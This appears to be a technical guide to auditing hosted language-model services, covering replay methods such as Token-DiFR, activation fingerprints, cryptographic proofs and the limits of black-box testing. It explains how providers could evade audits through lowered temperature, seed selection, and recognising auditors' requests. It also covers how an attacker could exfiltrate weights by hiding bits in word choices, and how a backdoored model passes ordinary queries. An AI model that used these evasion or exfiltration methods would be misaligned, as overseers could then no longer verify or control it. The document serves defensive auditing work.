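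A reference goes out of date when the provider makes a legitimate change. Some monitors avoid this problem by comparing current outputs with recent ones, as the logprob study did on live services. That suits a customer who wants warning of sudden changes, but it can't show that the service still matches what an auditor approved in March. Many small changes, each below the alarm threshold, could add up to a large departure from the approved version.

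The alternative is a fixed reference that the provider may replace only together with a new manifest. Before accepting the new configuration, the auditor should run the old prompts on it and record how much the answers changed. Otherwise a provider whose service fails a test could issue a new reference and pass. The old reference should stay on file, since a complaint about an answer given in April has to be judged against the configuration approved at that time. Each new chip or software version added to the pool of accepted setups needs the same care, because it widens the tolerance.

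Published prompts let customers, journalists and rival auditors repeat a test, but they also let a vendor tune its service to those prompts. A dishonest provider could even recognise them and answer from a better model. Moonshot's tool-calling check offers a compromise by making only half of the full test public, as the official set of 2,000 prompts that EvalScope uses. If a vendor does much better on the public half than on the other, the difference is worth investigating.

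A secret prompt is no longer secret once the auditor sends it, because the provider's servers receive the text. Repeated audits therefore need a supply of unused prompts, with expected answers that the auditor collected from the approved configuration on the day of the first audit. A monthly test that uses 100 fresh prompts for two years requires 2,400 in the reference from the start, since the approved configuration may not be available later to answer new ones.

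## Recomputing responses on a trusted copy

An auditor who can run the approved model can check single answers as well as large samples. The auditor sets up a trusted copy of the declared configuration, gives it a customer's request, and tests whether it picks the tokens the customer received.

Recomputing responses constrains a provider much more than comparing distributions does. A distribution test accepts any collection of answers with the right statistics, and even a single prompt has a vast number of plausible answers. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens it sampled had an average logprob of about −0.5. At that average, a 300-token answer has a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁵⁰, so the model could have given some 10⁶⁵ other answers about as likely.

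Most of that freedom disappears if the auditor knows the random seed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that with a known seed, rounding noise can change the choice of only about 2% of tokens. A 300-token answer would have about six such positions and, with two candidates at each, 2⁶ = 64 acceptable versions.

### How Token-DiFR scores a token

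Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference. It relies on Gumbel-Max, the name for the usual way of sampling with a seed, in which the software adds random noise to each logit and picks the highest total. For token i, the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, whose shape makes each token win exactly as often as the softmax formula prescribes. The auditor can recreate gᵢ from the seed. If t* is the token the customer received and t̂ is the token the trusted copy picks, the score is

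δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

Suppose a customer asks Harbour about running shoes at temperature 1, and the answer has reached the point where it names a brand.

| Next token | Logit on the trusted copy | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Brand B | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Brand C | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The trusted copy picks Brand B. If the customer also received Brand B, the score is 0. If the provider had secretly added a bonus of 1 to Brand A's logit, Brand A's total on the live server would be 6.2, the customer would receive Brand A, and the auditor would record a score of 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3. In the honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, only about one token in a thousand scored above 0.12, so 0.3 is suspicious but could still be chance.

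Sometimes the declared top-p rule, or a top-k rule that keeps only the k most likely tokens, would have excluded the served token. The score is then infinite, so the auditor caps all scores so that a few outliers don't dominate the result.

The trusted copy processes the request and the served answer together in one forward pass instead of generating its own answer. This yields the logits for every position at once. Each prediction is based on the text the customer saw, so an early rounding difference doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished answer is also three to five times faster than generating it.

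### From token scores to a verdict

One token is rarely conclusive, so the auditor averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold so that only 1% of batches from the pool of accepted setups exceed it.

For Llama-3.1-8B, honest tokens had an average score below 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the average of 300 tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.04/√300 ≈ 0.002. With 4-bit weights, the average score was 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.21, so the average of 300 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.012. A threshold near 0.01 would separate nearly all 300-token batches of honest output from those generated with 4-bit weights.

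### What the experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B in nine configurations each. One was the reference. Four were honest variants that changed the type of chip, split the work over four chips or used a different serving program. The other four each contained one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. Each configuration generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. The team reports about a million tokens per configuration, although its score tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

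The team reports that over 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the trusted copy. That holds for the two 8-billion-parameter models, at about 99%, but the rate for Qwen3-30B fell to 97% on an older chip and 95% with a different serving program. With 4-bit weights, 92–93% of tokens still matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% matched, because most tokens are so likely that the random noise rarely changes which one is chosen.

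The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models. It uses an AUC that counts only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, scaled so that guessing still scores 0.5.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

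The team also reports that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, so an auditor who can tolerate few false alarms should plan for about 1,000 tokens, or three or four answers. Zhu's rank-based test usually missed 8-bit weights, whereas Karvonen and colleagues say their method finds them within a few thousand tokens.

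The temperature change went undetected because the pool included two kinds of chip. When the trusted copy used the same chip and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Averaging the scores also failed to detect a simulated bug in which the software picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. When the team counted only the most extreme 0.01% of scores, they detected the bug every time with 10,000 tokens.

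The parties should agree on which setups count as honest before the first test. The setup with the different serving program used the same weights and was not an attempt to cheat, but its scores for Qwen3-30B were about as large as those of the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the accepted pool. A provider that used that program would have reason to object.

### A trick that defeats the simpler test

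An auditor without the seed can compute the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logprob that the trusted copy assigns to the served tokens. Compression raises this average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by lowering the temperature of the 4-bit model to about 0.89. The model then chose likely tokens more often, which brought the average back towards the reference value, and the test did little better than guessing.

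The trick failed against Token-DiFR, whose average score on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.04 to 0.05 because the lower temperature added more disagreements. Cross-entropy is still useful as a second test because it detected the small rise in temperature that Token-DiFR missed on Qwen3-30B. However, it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as compression.

The auditor doesn't need a seed at temperature 0. In November 2025, the team tested five public Llama-3.1-8B services at this setting, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were consistent with the 16-bit weights it advertised, and SiliconFlow's with its advertised 8-bit weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A provider that knew about such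 tests could serve the full model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting.

### Faster serving adds noise

Many providers speed up their services with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, replacing those it rejects. Checking tokens together involves different arithmetic from generating them one at a time. In an experiment in *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), checking four tokens at a time changed 90 of 150 answers at temperature 0, whereas rerunning ordinary decoding changed none of 60.

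Token-DiFR has not been tried on a service that uses speculative decoding. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the server record whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement, or the extra token added when every draft token is accepted. The auditor would also need the small model that drafts the tokens.

*MarginGate* (2026) reports, for five models, that when rounding noise from batching changes a token, the new token is usually among the leading candidates. A served token that the trusted copy ranks very low is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault than one it ranks second.

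A provider could also remove the noise. *CoRun* (2026) describes a serving method that makes each answer independent of the other requests in the batch. In a test of three models, all 32 prompts gave identical tokens and logprobs whether they ran alone or together, though each answer was at most eight tokens long. An auditor with the same chips and software could then require an exact match instead of using a threshold.

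### Activation fingerprints

A token is a coarse signal, because a compressed model often picks the same one as the original. Activations change even when the token doesn't. Activation-DiFR, from the same team, has the provider store a short fingerprint of the activations as it answers:

f = P·a

The vector a holds the thousands of activations at one token position. The random matrix P, which both sides know, reduces them to at most a few dozen numbers while roughly preserving distances. The auditor runs the served text through the trusted copy, computes the fingerprint f̂, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. On Qwen3-30B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 were enough to detect the 8-bit cache.

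TOPLOC, an earlier method, stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, it needed more data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy. For the 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B, with the provider and the auditor on different chips, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

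Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A provider could have a copywriter draft an advertisement for Brand A, run the approved model over the finished text and store the activations. The auditor's copy would produce the same fingerprint from that text, which would prove that the activations match the text but not that the model's sampling produced it. Consistent with this, Activation-DiFR did no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed or a changed temperature in tests with 16 tokens and few false alarms allowed.

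A provider could write answers with a small model, then run the large one over them once to get valid fingerprints. This could save a good deal of money because reading a finished text costs much less than generating it, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would gain nothing, since it still has to run the full model. They recommend using the fingerprints together with Token-DiFR, which would catch the substitution because the small model's tokens would not match the seed.

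### Checking one block at a time

Both methods require the model's weights, so customers can use them only on open-weight models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a system called AFTUNE for models whose weights must stay secret. It covers both fine-tuning and inference, and it checks an answer as follows:

1. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks. While answering, it stores the activations that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the customer.
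2. After receiving the hashes, the customer picks a block at random.
3. A protected environment on the provider's premises loads the weights of that block only and compares the hashes of the weights and the stored activations with the published ones.
4. It recomputes the block and accepts the result if ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ is below a tolerance, where y is the stored output and ŷ the recomputed one. Only the verdict leaves the environment.

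Because one block fits in 16 GB of protected memory, the main service can run on ordinary graphics chips. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, recording added 4–15% to response time and took up about 1–4 MB per request. A check took 6–27 seconds. Larger blocks slowed the service less but took longer to check.

A random check can miss a fault that affects only a few blocks. If a provider tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a share π of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one is about

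P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

A smaller model fails the check in every block, so checking one block is enough to detect it. A steering vector might affect only one block in eight. A single check would detect it 12.5% of the time, and one check on each of 20 answers would detect it at least once about 93% of the time. The provider can't limit its changes to unchecked blocks, because it has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick.

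With 16-bit numbers, recomputation errors were sometimes as large as the smallest deliberate change that could alter the model's prediction, so a tolerance that allows for these errors could also let a dishonest provider's change pass. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and Jin and colleagues treat 32 bits as the minimum for checking inference. Many services run 16-bit weights, so meeting this minimum would double the memory they need for the model. The check covers only the model's own outputs, so detecting a brand bonus that the sampler applies afterwards would require a separate replay with the seed.

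*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also relies on random checks. The provider commits to a hash of the whole computation, then reveals a few values along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, and attempts to forge a computation for Llama-2-7B failed. The guarantee is only statistical, but repeated requests strengthen it. In another version, two competing servers run the same computation. If their answers differ, a referee can narrow the dispute to one step and see which server is wrong.

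### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that an answer came from weights that match a published hash, without revealing the weights. The guarantee is mathematical, so the auditor doesn't need a trusted copy of the model or have to trust a chip maker.

Proofs take a long time to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B and another that needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of LLaMA-2-13B. At the second rate, the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Anchuri and colleagues still put the proving time in 2026 at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At present a provider could prove a few disputed answers, but not its ordinary traffic.

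*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the layers, and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters. The method first converts the model into a form that suits the proof. In a test on ordinary text, the converted model's first choice of token differed from the 32-bit original's about 15% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 8.5% higher. The proof applies only to the converted model, so unless the provider serves that version to customers, a valid proof doesn't show how the provider produced their answers.

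Proofs can also certify a property of a model, such as its accuracy on a set of test questions, but their assumptions can fail. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) trained models with carefully constructed data to pass such a certification. An attacker could prove over 99% accuracy on the audit questions with a model that scored under 30% on new questions of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but it certified accuracy only on the fixed set of questions. The paper proposes stricter definitions and a protocol that meets them. The attack does not affect a proof that a particular answer came from particular weights, but it shows that knowing which weights ran gives little information about how they behave on other inputs.

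### Replay against weight theft

Providers can also recompute answers to detect theft of their model's weights. An attacker who controls an inference server could steal the weights by hiding them in ordinary replies, for example by choosing between two suitable words to encode a 0 or a 1. Rinberg and colleagues propose that the service's gateway log every request, answer and seed, along with the model release and code version. A separate server then recomputes a random share of the answers, and the security team examines any that are inconsistent with the recomputation.

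Recomputing responses limits how much information an attacker can hide in them. A position with only one acceptable token can carry no hidden information, and a position with two can carry one bit. Adding these amounts across a response gives the most that could leak undetected. For Qwen3-30B, this was under 0.5% of the information the text could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing 1 TB of weights through about 1 TB of responses a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1%, but its introduction gives 0.01%.

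The raw scores were not reliable enough alone, because about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens from Qwen3-30B received the worst possible score. The team therefore classed a token as dangerous only if it scored badly and the trusted copy also ranked it below the first few candidates.

An auditor could use a server like this almost unchanged, and it catches faults and bugs as well as theft. But Rinberg and colleagues assume that the provider's log and recomputation server can be trusted and that the attacker is elsewhere. If the provider itself is under audit, someone else has to control the log and the server.

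### What an auditor needs for a closed model

The auditor needs either the weights or supervised use of a replay server. Few developers would hand over the weights of a leading model, so a server on the provider's premises is more realistic. The approved manifest would be loaded on the server, an attestation would show that the server is running it, and the results would go straight to the auditor. The server should use the same chips and software as the live service, because the tests are less sensitive when these differ.

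For each answer, the provider also has to supply a log entry with

- the complete text that the model read, including the system prompt, retrieved pages and notes from earlier conversations;
- the sampling settings and the seed;
- the answer itself and the hash of the manifest in force;
- the route the request took, and the draft model if the service uses speculative decoding.

Many services would have to start assigning a seed to every request. According to *Break Step* (2026), vLLM gives a request its own random generator only if the request has a seed, and samples all the others together. The seeds must also differ, because two requests with the same seed receive the same random numbers at each step.

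The provider also should not be able to choose the seed after seeing the answers. Suppose Harbour names Brand A in 20% of its answers. The provider could generate two answers with different seeds, keep one that names Brand A if either does, and log its seed. Brand A would then appear in 36% of answers, and every answer would pass the replay. To prevent this, the customer can send the seed with the request, or the provider can compute it from the request with a secret key it committed to beforehand.

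The auditor should not rely only on its own test requests, which a provider could recognise, but should also draw answers at random from the log of real traffic. The provider should commit to the log before the draw, and customers should be able to check that their own requests are in it. If the provider sends 5% of requests to a smaller model, a random draw of 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one from that model. Detecting the same diversion by comparing brand names would take about 8,700 answers. Recomputing costs little, as Karvonen and colleagues put the price at a few dollars per million tokens generated.

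Real traffic contains people's private conversations, and keeping complete logs conflicts with promises to delete those conversations. The replay can run in a protected environment that gives the auditor scores but no text, as AFTUNE does with its verdicts. If the auditor samples every day, the provider can delete each day's log soon afterwards and keep only hashes and scores. When an answer fails the check, somebody may have to read it to find out why. The auditor could ask the customer for permission then, or start with answers customers have volunteered.

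### Which of the six changes replay exposes

| Change | Result of a replay | What the auditor must get right |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Exposed within about 1,000 tokens | Use the same kind of chip and software |
| Edited hidden prompt | Exposed if the copy reads the approved prompt | Don't rely on the logged prompt alone |
| Steering vector | Should be exposed, though none of these studies tested one | Check every block, or many answers |
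| Brand bonus | Exposed by tokens and seeds, missed by fingerprints | Examine the places where answers name a brand |
| Looser misuse filter | Missed by a replay of the model alone | Rerun the filter too, on blocked requests as well |
| Smaller model for some users | Exposed if the replay includes their answers | Draw at random from a complete log |

If the provider has inserted a sentence into the hidden prompt and the log records it, a trusted copy given the logged text will reproduce the answer perfectly, so the match won't reveal the change. To detect it, the auditor has to compare the logged prompt with the manifest or replay the answer using the approved prompt instead.

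The brand bonus affects only a few tokens, so an average over thousands of ordinary ones would hide it. In the earlier example, a bonus of 1 raised a brand's share from 20% to 40%. With the seed fixed, about one shopping answer in five would then name a different brand than the trusted copy does. A few dozen shopping answers should be enough to reveal the bonus. Comparing brand shares takes about as many answers but also requires a declared share, whereas a replay shows the exact word that changed.

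The filter is a separate program and is usually easier to check. The auditor can run the approved classifier on logged requests and compare its decisions with those of the live service. The log must include blocked requests and their filter scores, or the auditor can't tell whether the threshold has changed.

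## What testing from outside cannot establish

An auditor who only sends requests and reads answers can often tell that a service no longer matches its reference, but not what caused the difference. The auditor also learns little about kinds of request they never sent, and can be completely misled if the provider recognises them and serves everyone else a different configuration.

### Different causes, identical answers

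Camargo proves that a score adjustment can make one model reproduce another model's output probabilities exactly. Let P(w) be the probability that the first model gives to token w in some context, and Q(w) the probability that the second model gives to it. The provider adds the following number to the first model's score for each token:

λs(w) = log [Q(w) / P(w)]

Adding a number to a score multiplies the token's probability by e raised to that number, after which the softmax formula rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The served probability is therefore proportional to

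P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w)

The values of Q already add up to 1, so the rescaling changes nothing and the first model now behaves like the second. The proof requires only that P give a nonzero probability to every token Q can produce, because a bonus cannot raise a probability of zero.

Suppose a shopping question leaves Harbour's model with only two possible next tokens, Brand A and Brand B. The provider could retrain the model or keep the original and adjust its scores for those tokens.

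| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 80% |
| Retrained model | 40% | 60% |
| Adjustment to the original's scores | ln(0.40/0.20) = +0.69 | ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 |
| Original model after the adjustment | 0.20 × 2 = 40% | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% |

Customers see Brand A in 40% of answers whether the model picked up a preference for it in training or someone paid to promote it. A bonus of 0.98 for Brand A, with no change to Brand B, is enough to produce the same result. Collecting more answers measures the 40% more precisely but can't show which one caused it. A regulator would treat the two very differently, since somebody decided on the promotion and may have sold it, while the learned preference could be an accident. Camargo argues that hidden prompts, retrieved material, steering vectors and sampler settings can create the same ambiguity.

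### How far the proof matters in practice

The proof does not account for the computation the adjustment would require. It covers one context at a time, but to imitate the second model on every prompt, the provider would need Q for each token of each answer, and in general the only way to get Q is to run the second model. A provider trying to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one would therefore have to run both and would save nothing.

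Narrow adjustments are easy to make. A provider can favor a brand by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of a short list of tokens, and some extra training on advertisements might produce much the same answers to shopping questions. Outside testers may then be unable to tell which method was used. This ambiguity is most troublesome for small, targeted preferences, which are also the ones a provider would have most reason to hide.

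Auditors often have more evidence than the answers alone. Camargo acknowledges that logprobs, open weights, timing measurements, controlled experiments and documentation can narrow down the cause considerably. The table shows some of these applied to Harbour.

| Evidence | How it could help | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Brand A's logprob implies 20%, but 40% of answers name it, which points to an adjustment made afterwards | The service may calculate logprobs after the adjustment |
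| Trusted copy of the declared weights | Brand A's odds are higher than the copy's by the same factor on every prompt, which points to a fixed bonus | The provider could build the same constant into the model's last layer |
| Response times | Answers take longer, which may point to an added search step | Busy servers also slow answers |
| A second access route | Answers changed in the app but not through the API, which points to the app | The app may differ from the API in several ways |
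| Date of the change | It matches an entry in the change log | The provider may have made several changes that week |

A bonus of 1 multiplies a brand's odds by 2.7 on every prompt. It would raise the brand's probability from 5% to about 13% on one prompt, from 20% to 40% on another and from 60% to 80% on a third. Extra training would probably shift the odds less evenly across prompts, so a constant factor is good evidence of a bonus, though not proof.

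Even engineers with full access can struggle to find a cause. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to Claude Code and two related products were responsible:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
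- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added limits on the length of replies to the system prompt. It removed them on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad decline. At first, staff did not reproduce the problems in their own use or in internal evaluations, and the deletion bug took over a week to track down. Engineers then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, reran a wider set of tests, and found that the length limits had lowered scores on one of them by 3%.

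Outsiders can't remove lines from a hidden prompt. They could still have narrowed down the cause by running the same tasks every week through Claude Code and directly through the API, which the changes did not affect. A decline in Claude Code alone would have suggested that the product had a fault and the weights were unchanged.

Comparing routes can also reveal differences that a version number doesn't show. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview by two routes. Eleven graders rated the responses harmful for 57% of the requests on one route and 12% on the other. The gap remained when both routes returned the same version string. This is one person's test of one model, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The scores alone can't show whether a filter, a prompt or different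 weights produced it.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to identify the substitute model itself when a relay, a company that resells access to other developers' models, does not serve the advertised one. The auditor asks the service to choose at random from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours, sending each of five prompts 50 times. Models tend to favour different options, so the auditor can compare the frequencies of the answers with a stored profile of the advertised model. If they differ, the auditor calculates which model from a list of candidates would have been most likely to give those answers. In simulations this usually picked the right one.

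The method works only if the substitute is on the list of candidates. For some models, configuration changes, some of them minor, also made the test report a mismatch even though the advertised model was running. If the auditor assumes complete substitution, the calculation always returns the best-fitting candidate, so a hidden prompt could lead the auditor to identify a model that never ran as the substitute. Miao and colleagues say that the mismatch test alone can't distinguish model substitution from retrieval, tools or other changes to the service.

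The cause of a change doesn't always matter. A school that chose Harbour because of an audit in March can ask the provider to explain once it knows the answers have changed.

### Changes that affect few requests

If a change affects a share f of requests, a random request misses it with probability 1 − f. The probability that n independent requests all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a change affects a random fraction f of requests, an auditor needs about 3/f requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. For f = 0.1%, the chance of never encountering it is 37% after 1,000 requests and 5% after 3,000.

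In August 2025, a routing fault affected some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. The shares of requests affected, which Anthropic published, show how widely f can vary for a single fault.

| Share of requests affected | Where and when | Chance that 1,000 requests all miss it | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Worst hour, 31 August | Practically zero | 18 |
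| 0.8% | From 5 August | 0.03% | 373 |
| 0.18% | Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 17% | 1,663 |
| Under 0.0004% | Google's Vertex AI | Over 99% | More than 700,000 |

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every affected answer. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and the auditor's check flags 10% of affected answers. If the check never flags a good answer, the auditor needs about 3,700 requests instead of 373. If it also flags 1% of good answers, the fault raises the share of flagged answers only from 1% to 1.07%, and detecting that difference takes about 150,000 requests. Even a very large test can therefore miss a rare fault whose effects are hard to see.

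The requests also have to be independent. Anthropic explained that its routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. If an auditor sends 3,000 requests to such a service in 30 long conversations, the sample is closer to 30 random draws than to 3,000. With f = 0.1%, all 30 would miss the fault 97% of the time. The auditor should start a new conversation for each request and spread the requests over many accounts.

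Random requests are even less likely to reveal a change that the provider aims at particular people or topics. For example, a change might apply only in a region with 2% of traffic, to the 10% of users there on a free trial, and to the 1% of their questions that concern one political dispute. It would affect 0.002% of all requests. An auditor would need about 150,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of encountering it, and an auditor with no account in that region would never encounter it.

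Camargo describes an even narrower possibility, in which the strength of the adjustment depends on the system's estimate of how receptive each user is. An account with no history might get the weakest version. Camargo presents this as technically feasible but does not claim that anyone has deployed it.

Auditors can get by with fewer queries if they choose them well. *Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests this on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reports how many queries an auditor needs to tell a trusted copy from versions with compressed weights, extra training or a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when it reads a certain trigger. The choice of queries mattered more than the type of alteration. The backdoored model passed every ordinary set of queries, but a single query designed around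 the trigger exposed it. Auditors of commercial services rarely know what the trigger would be, and results on GPT-2 may not carry over to much larger models.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can test likely combinations deliberately. Twenty countries, three types of subscription and 50 sensitive topics make 3,000 combinations. If the change in the earlier example alters every answer it applies to, and its combination is on the list, the auditor will find it within 3,000 requests instead of 150,000. The harder tasks are thinking of the right topics and obtaining ordinary accounts in 20 countries.

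*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing framework, relies on the argument that a provider cheating to make money has to do so on a substantial share of requests, which makes this type of cheating easier to detect. If a smaller model costs half as much to run, sending it 0.1% of requests saves only 0.05% of the cost. Sending it 10% saves 5%, but a random sample of 29 answers from real traffic would then have a 95% chance of including at least one from the smaller model.

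The argument doesn't cover accidental faults, which have no motive, or political and commercial steering, where influencing the answers to a few questions may be worth a lot. Some kinds of cheating also can't be detected from any number of answers. *IMMACULATE* gives the example of a provider that charges for more tokens than the model used, which leaves no sign in the output.

### Substitution in part of the traffic

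Cai and colleagues tested output-based methods against providers that try to avoid detection. The existing tests were less likely to detect a substitution when the provider made it on only some requests, or only on selected ones. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the paper as finding that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

Simple arithmetic explains the loss of power. If a provider sends a random share π of requests to another model, the served probabilities are a mixture:

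S = (1 − π)P + πQ

If a service S answers a fraction π of requests with a substitute model Q and the rest with the declared model P, the difference between the service and the declared model is S − P = π(Q − P). At π = 10%, this difference is a tenth of what it would be under full substitution. The number of answers a test needs grows roughly as 1/π², so the test needs about a hundred times as many as it would under full substitution.

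Newer tests rely on larger differences between models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions about facts near the limit of what a model knows, where each model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a provider and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. In simulations of mixed traffic, it detected the substitution 95% of the time when 15% of requests went to the other model. These simulations assumed that the provider diverts requests at random and at a constant rate.

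Fang and colleagues audited 28 real endpoints on six platforms and found seven statistically inconsistent with their references. This is evidence of a mismatch, but a comparison of outputs can't show that those endpoints were running a substitute model.

### Providers that recognise the auditor

A dishonest provider would be harder to catch if, instead of diverting requests at random, it used the approved configuration for requests that look like tests and another configuration for the rest. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule this out on its own. If the provider recognises every request the auditor sends, the auditor receives exactly the answers an honest provider would have given, so no calculation on those answers can tell the two apart. A test with a 5% false positive rate would flag this provider 5% of the time, just as often as an honest one.

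In practice the provider would probably recognise only some of the auditor's requests. If half of the requests get special treatment, the differences the auditor sees are half as large, and the test needs about four times as many answers. The earlier test for a 5% diversion would need about 35,000 instead of 8,700.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a related problem, in which the provider changes the configuration and tunes the new version to give the old answers to the auditor's prompts, so there is no second system to find. They conclude that no prompt-based test can catch a provider that has optimised against the test's prompts, even if the auditor can send unlimited requests.

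Some of the cheapest tests are the easiest for a provider to recognise. Logprob tracking sends the letter "x" every hour, and Miao's test repeats five unusual prompts 50 times each. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test so that its queries follow no obvious pattern. Ristea and Mavroudis add that auditors should vary their accounts, locations, network addresses and habits of use, since each of these can identify them. These measures make tests harder to recognise, but an auditor can't prove that the provider hasn't recognised them.

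None of the known incidents at xAI, OpenAI or Anthropic involved special treatment of auditors. Relays have a more direct incentive to substitute models, because they can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. Miao and colleagues cite measurements showing that some unofficial resellers made false claims about models to customers, but this isn't evidence that they schemed to deceive auditors.

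### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In a well-known precedent, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The cars passed laboratory tests for years, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed that the controls worked differently on the road.

In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so the instruments and method were unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results.

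The road tests detected the problem but did not identify its cause. Regulators in California and at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year, and the company blamed technical problems. It admitted to using the software in September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. Identifying the cause therefore depended on the regulators' power to refuse approval.

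An AI service is harder to measure in ordinary use than a car. The engineers could drive a Volkswagen wherever they liked, and its software could not identify who had hired them, but an auditor's requests to a hosted model arrive on the provider's own servers from an account the provider can inspect.

### Checking what ordinary users receive

Auditors can prevent a provider from treating audited requests differently by choosing which answers to check after the provider has given them, either from the log of real traffic or from past conversations that customers volunteer. This works because nobody knows at the time of a request whether it will be audited.

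The auditor must still be able to check each answer individually, by replaying it on a trusted copy or verifying its signature. Volunteers may also differ from other customers, because people who suspect a fault are more likely to come forward. This helps to find the fault but exaggerates how common it is. In 2026, Anthropic said that users' feedback reports and reproducible examples had made it possible to identify the problems in Claude Code.

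Without a replay or signatures, the auditor can compare answers to accounts that the provider knows belong to the auditor with answers to volunteers' ordinary accounts. Both groups ask similar questions in the same week. If Harbour names Brand A first in 50% of answers to the auditor and 60% of answers to volunteers, about 390 answers to each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 5% significance.

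Honest providers also give different accounts different configurations, for example during an A/B test, so the auditor needs the signed routing list to see whether a declared experiment explains a difference between accounts. The volunteers should put the questions in their own words, since hundreds of identical prompts would be easy to spot. The comparison also depends on a right to test without notice, which the auditor must obtain in the contract.

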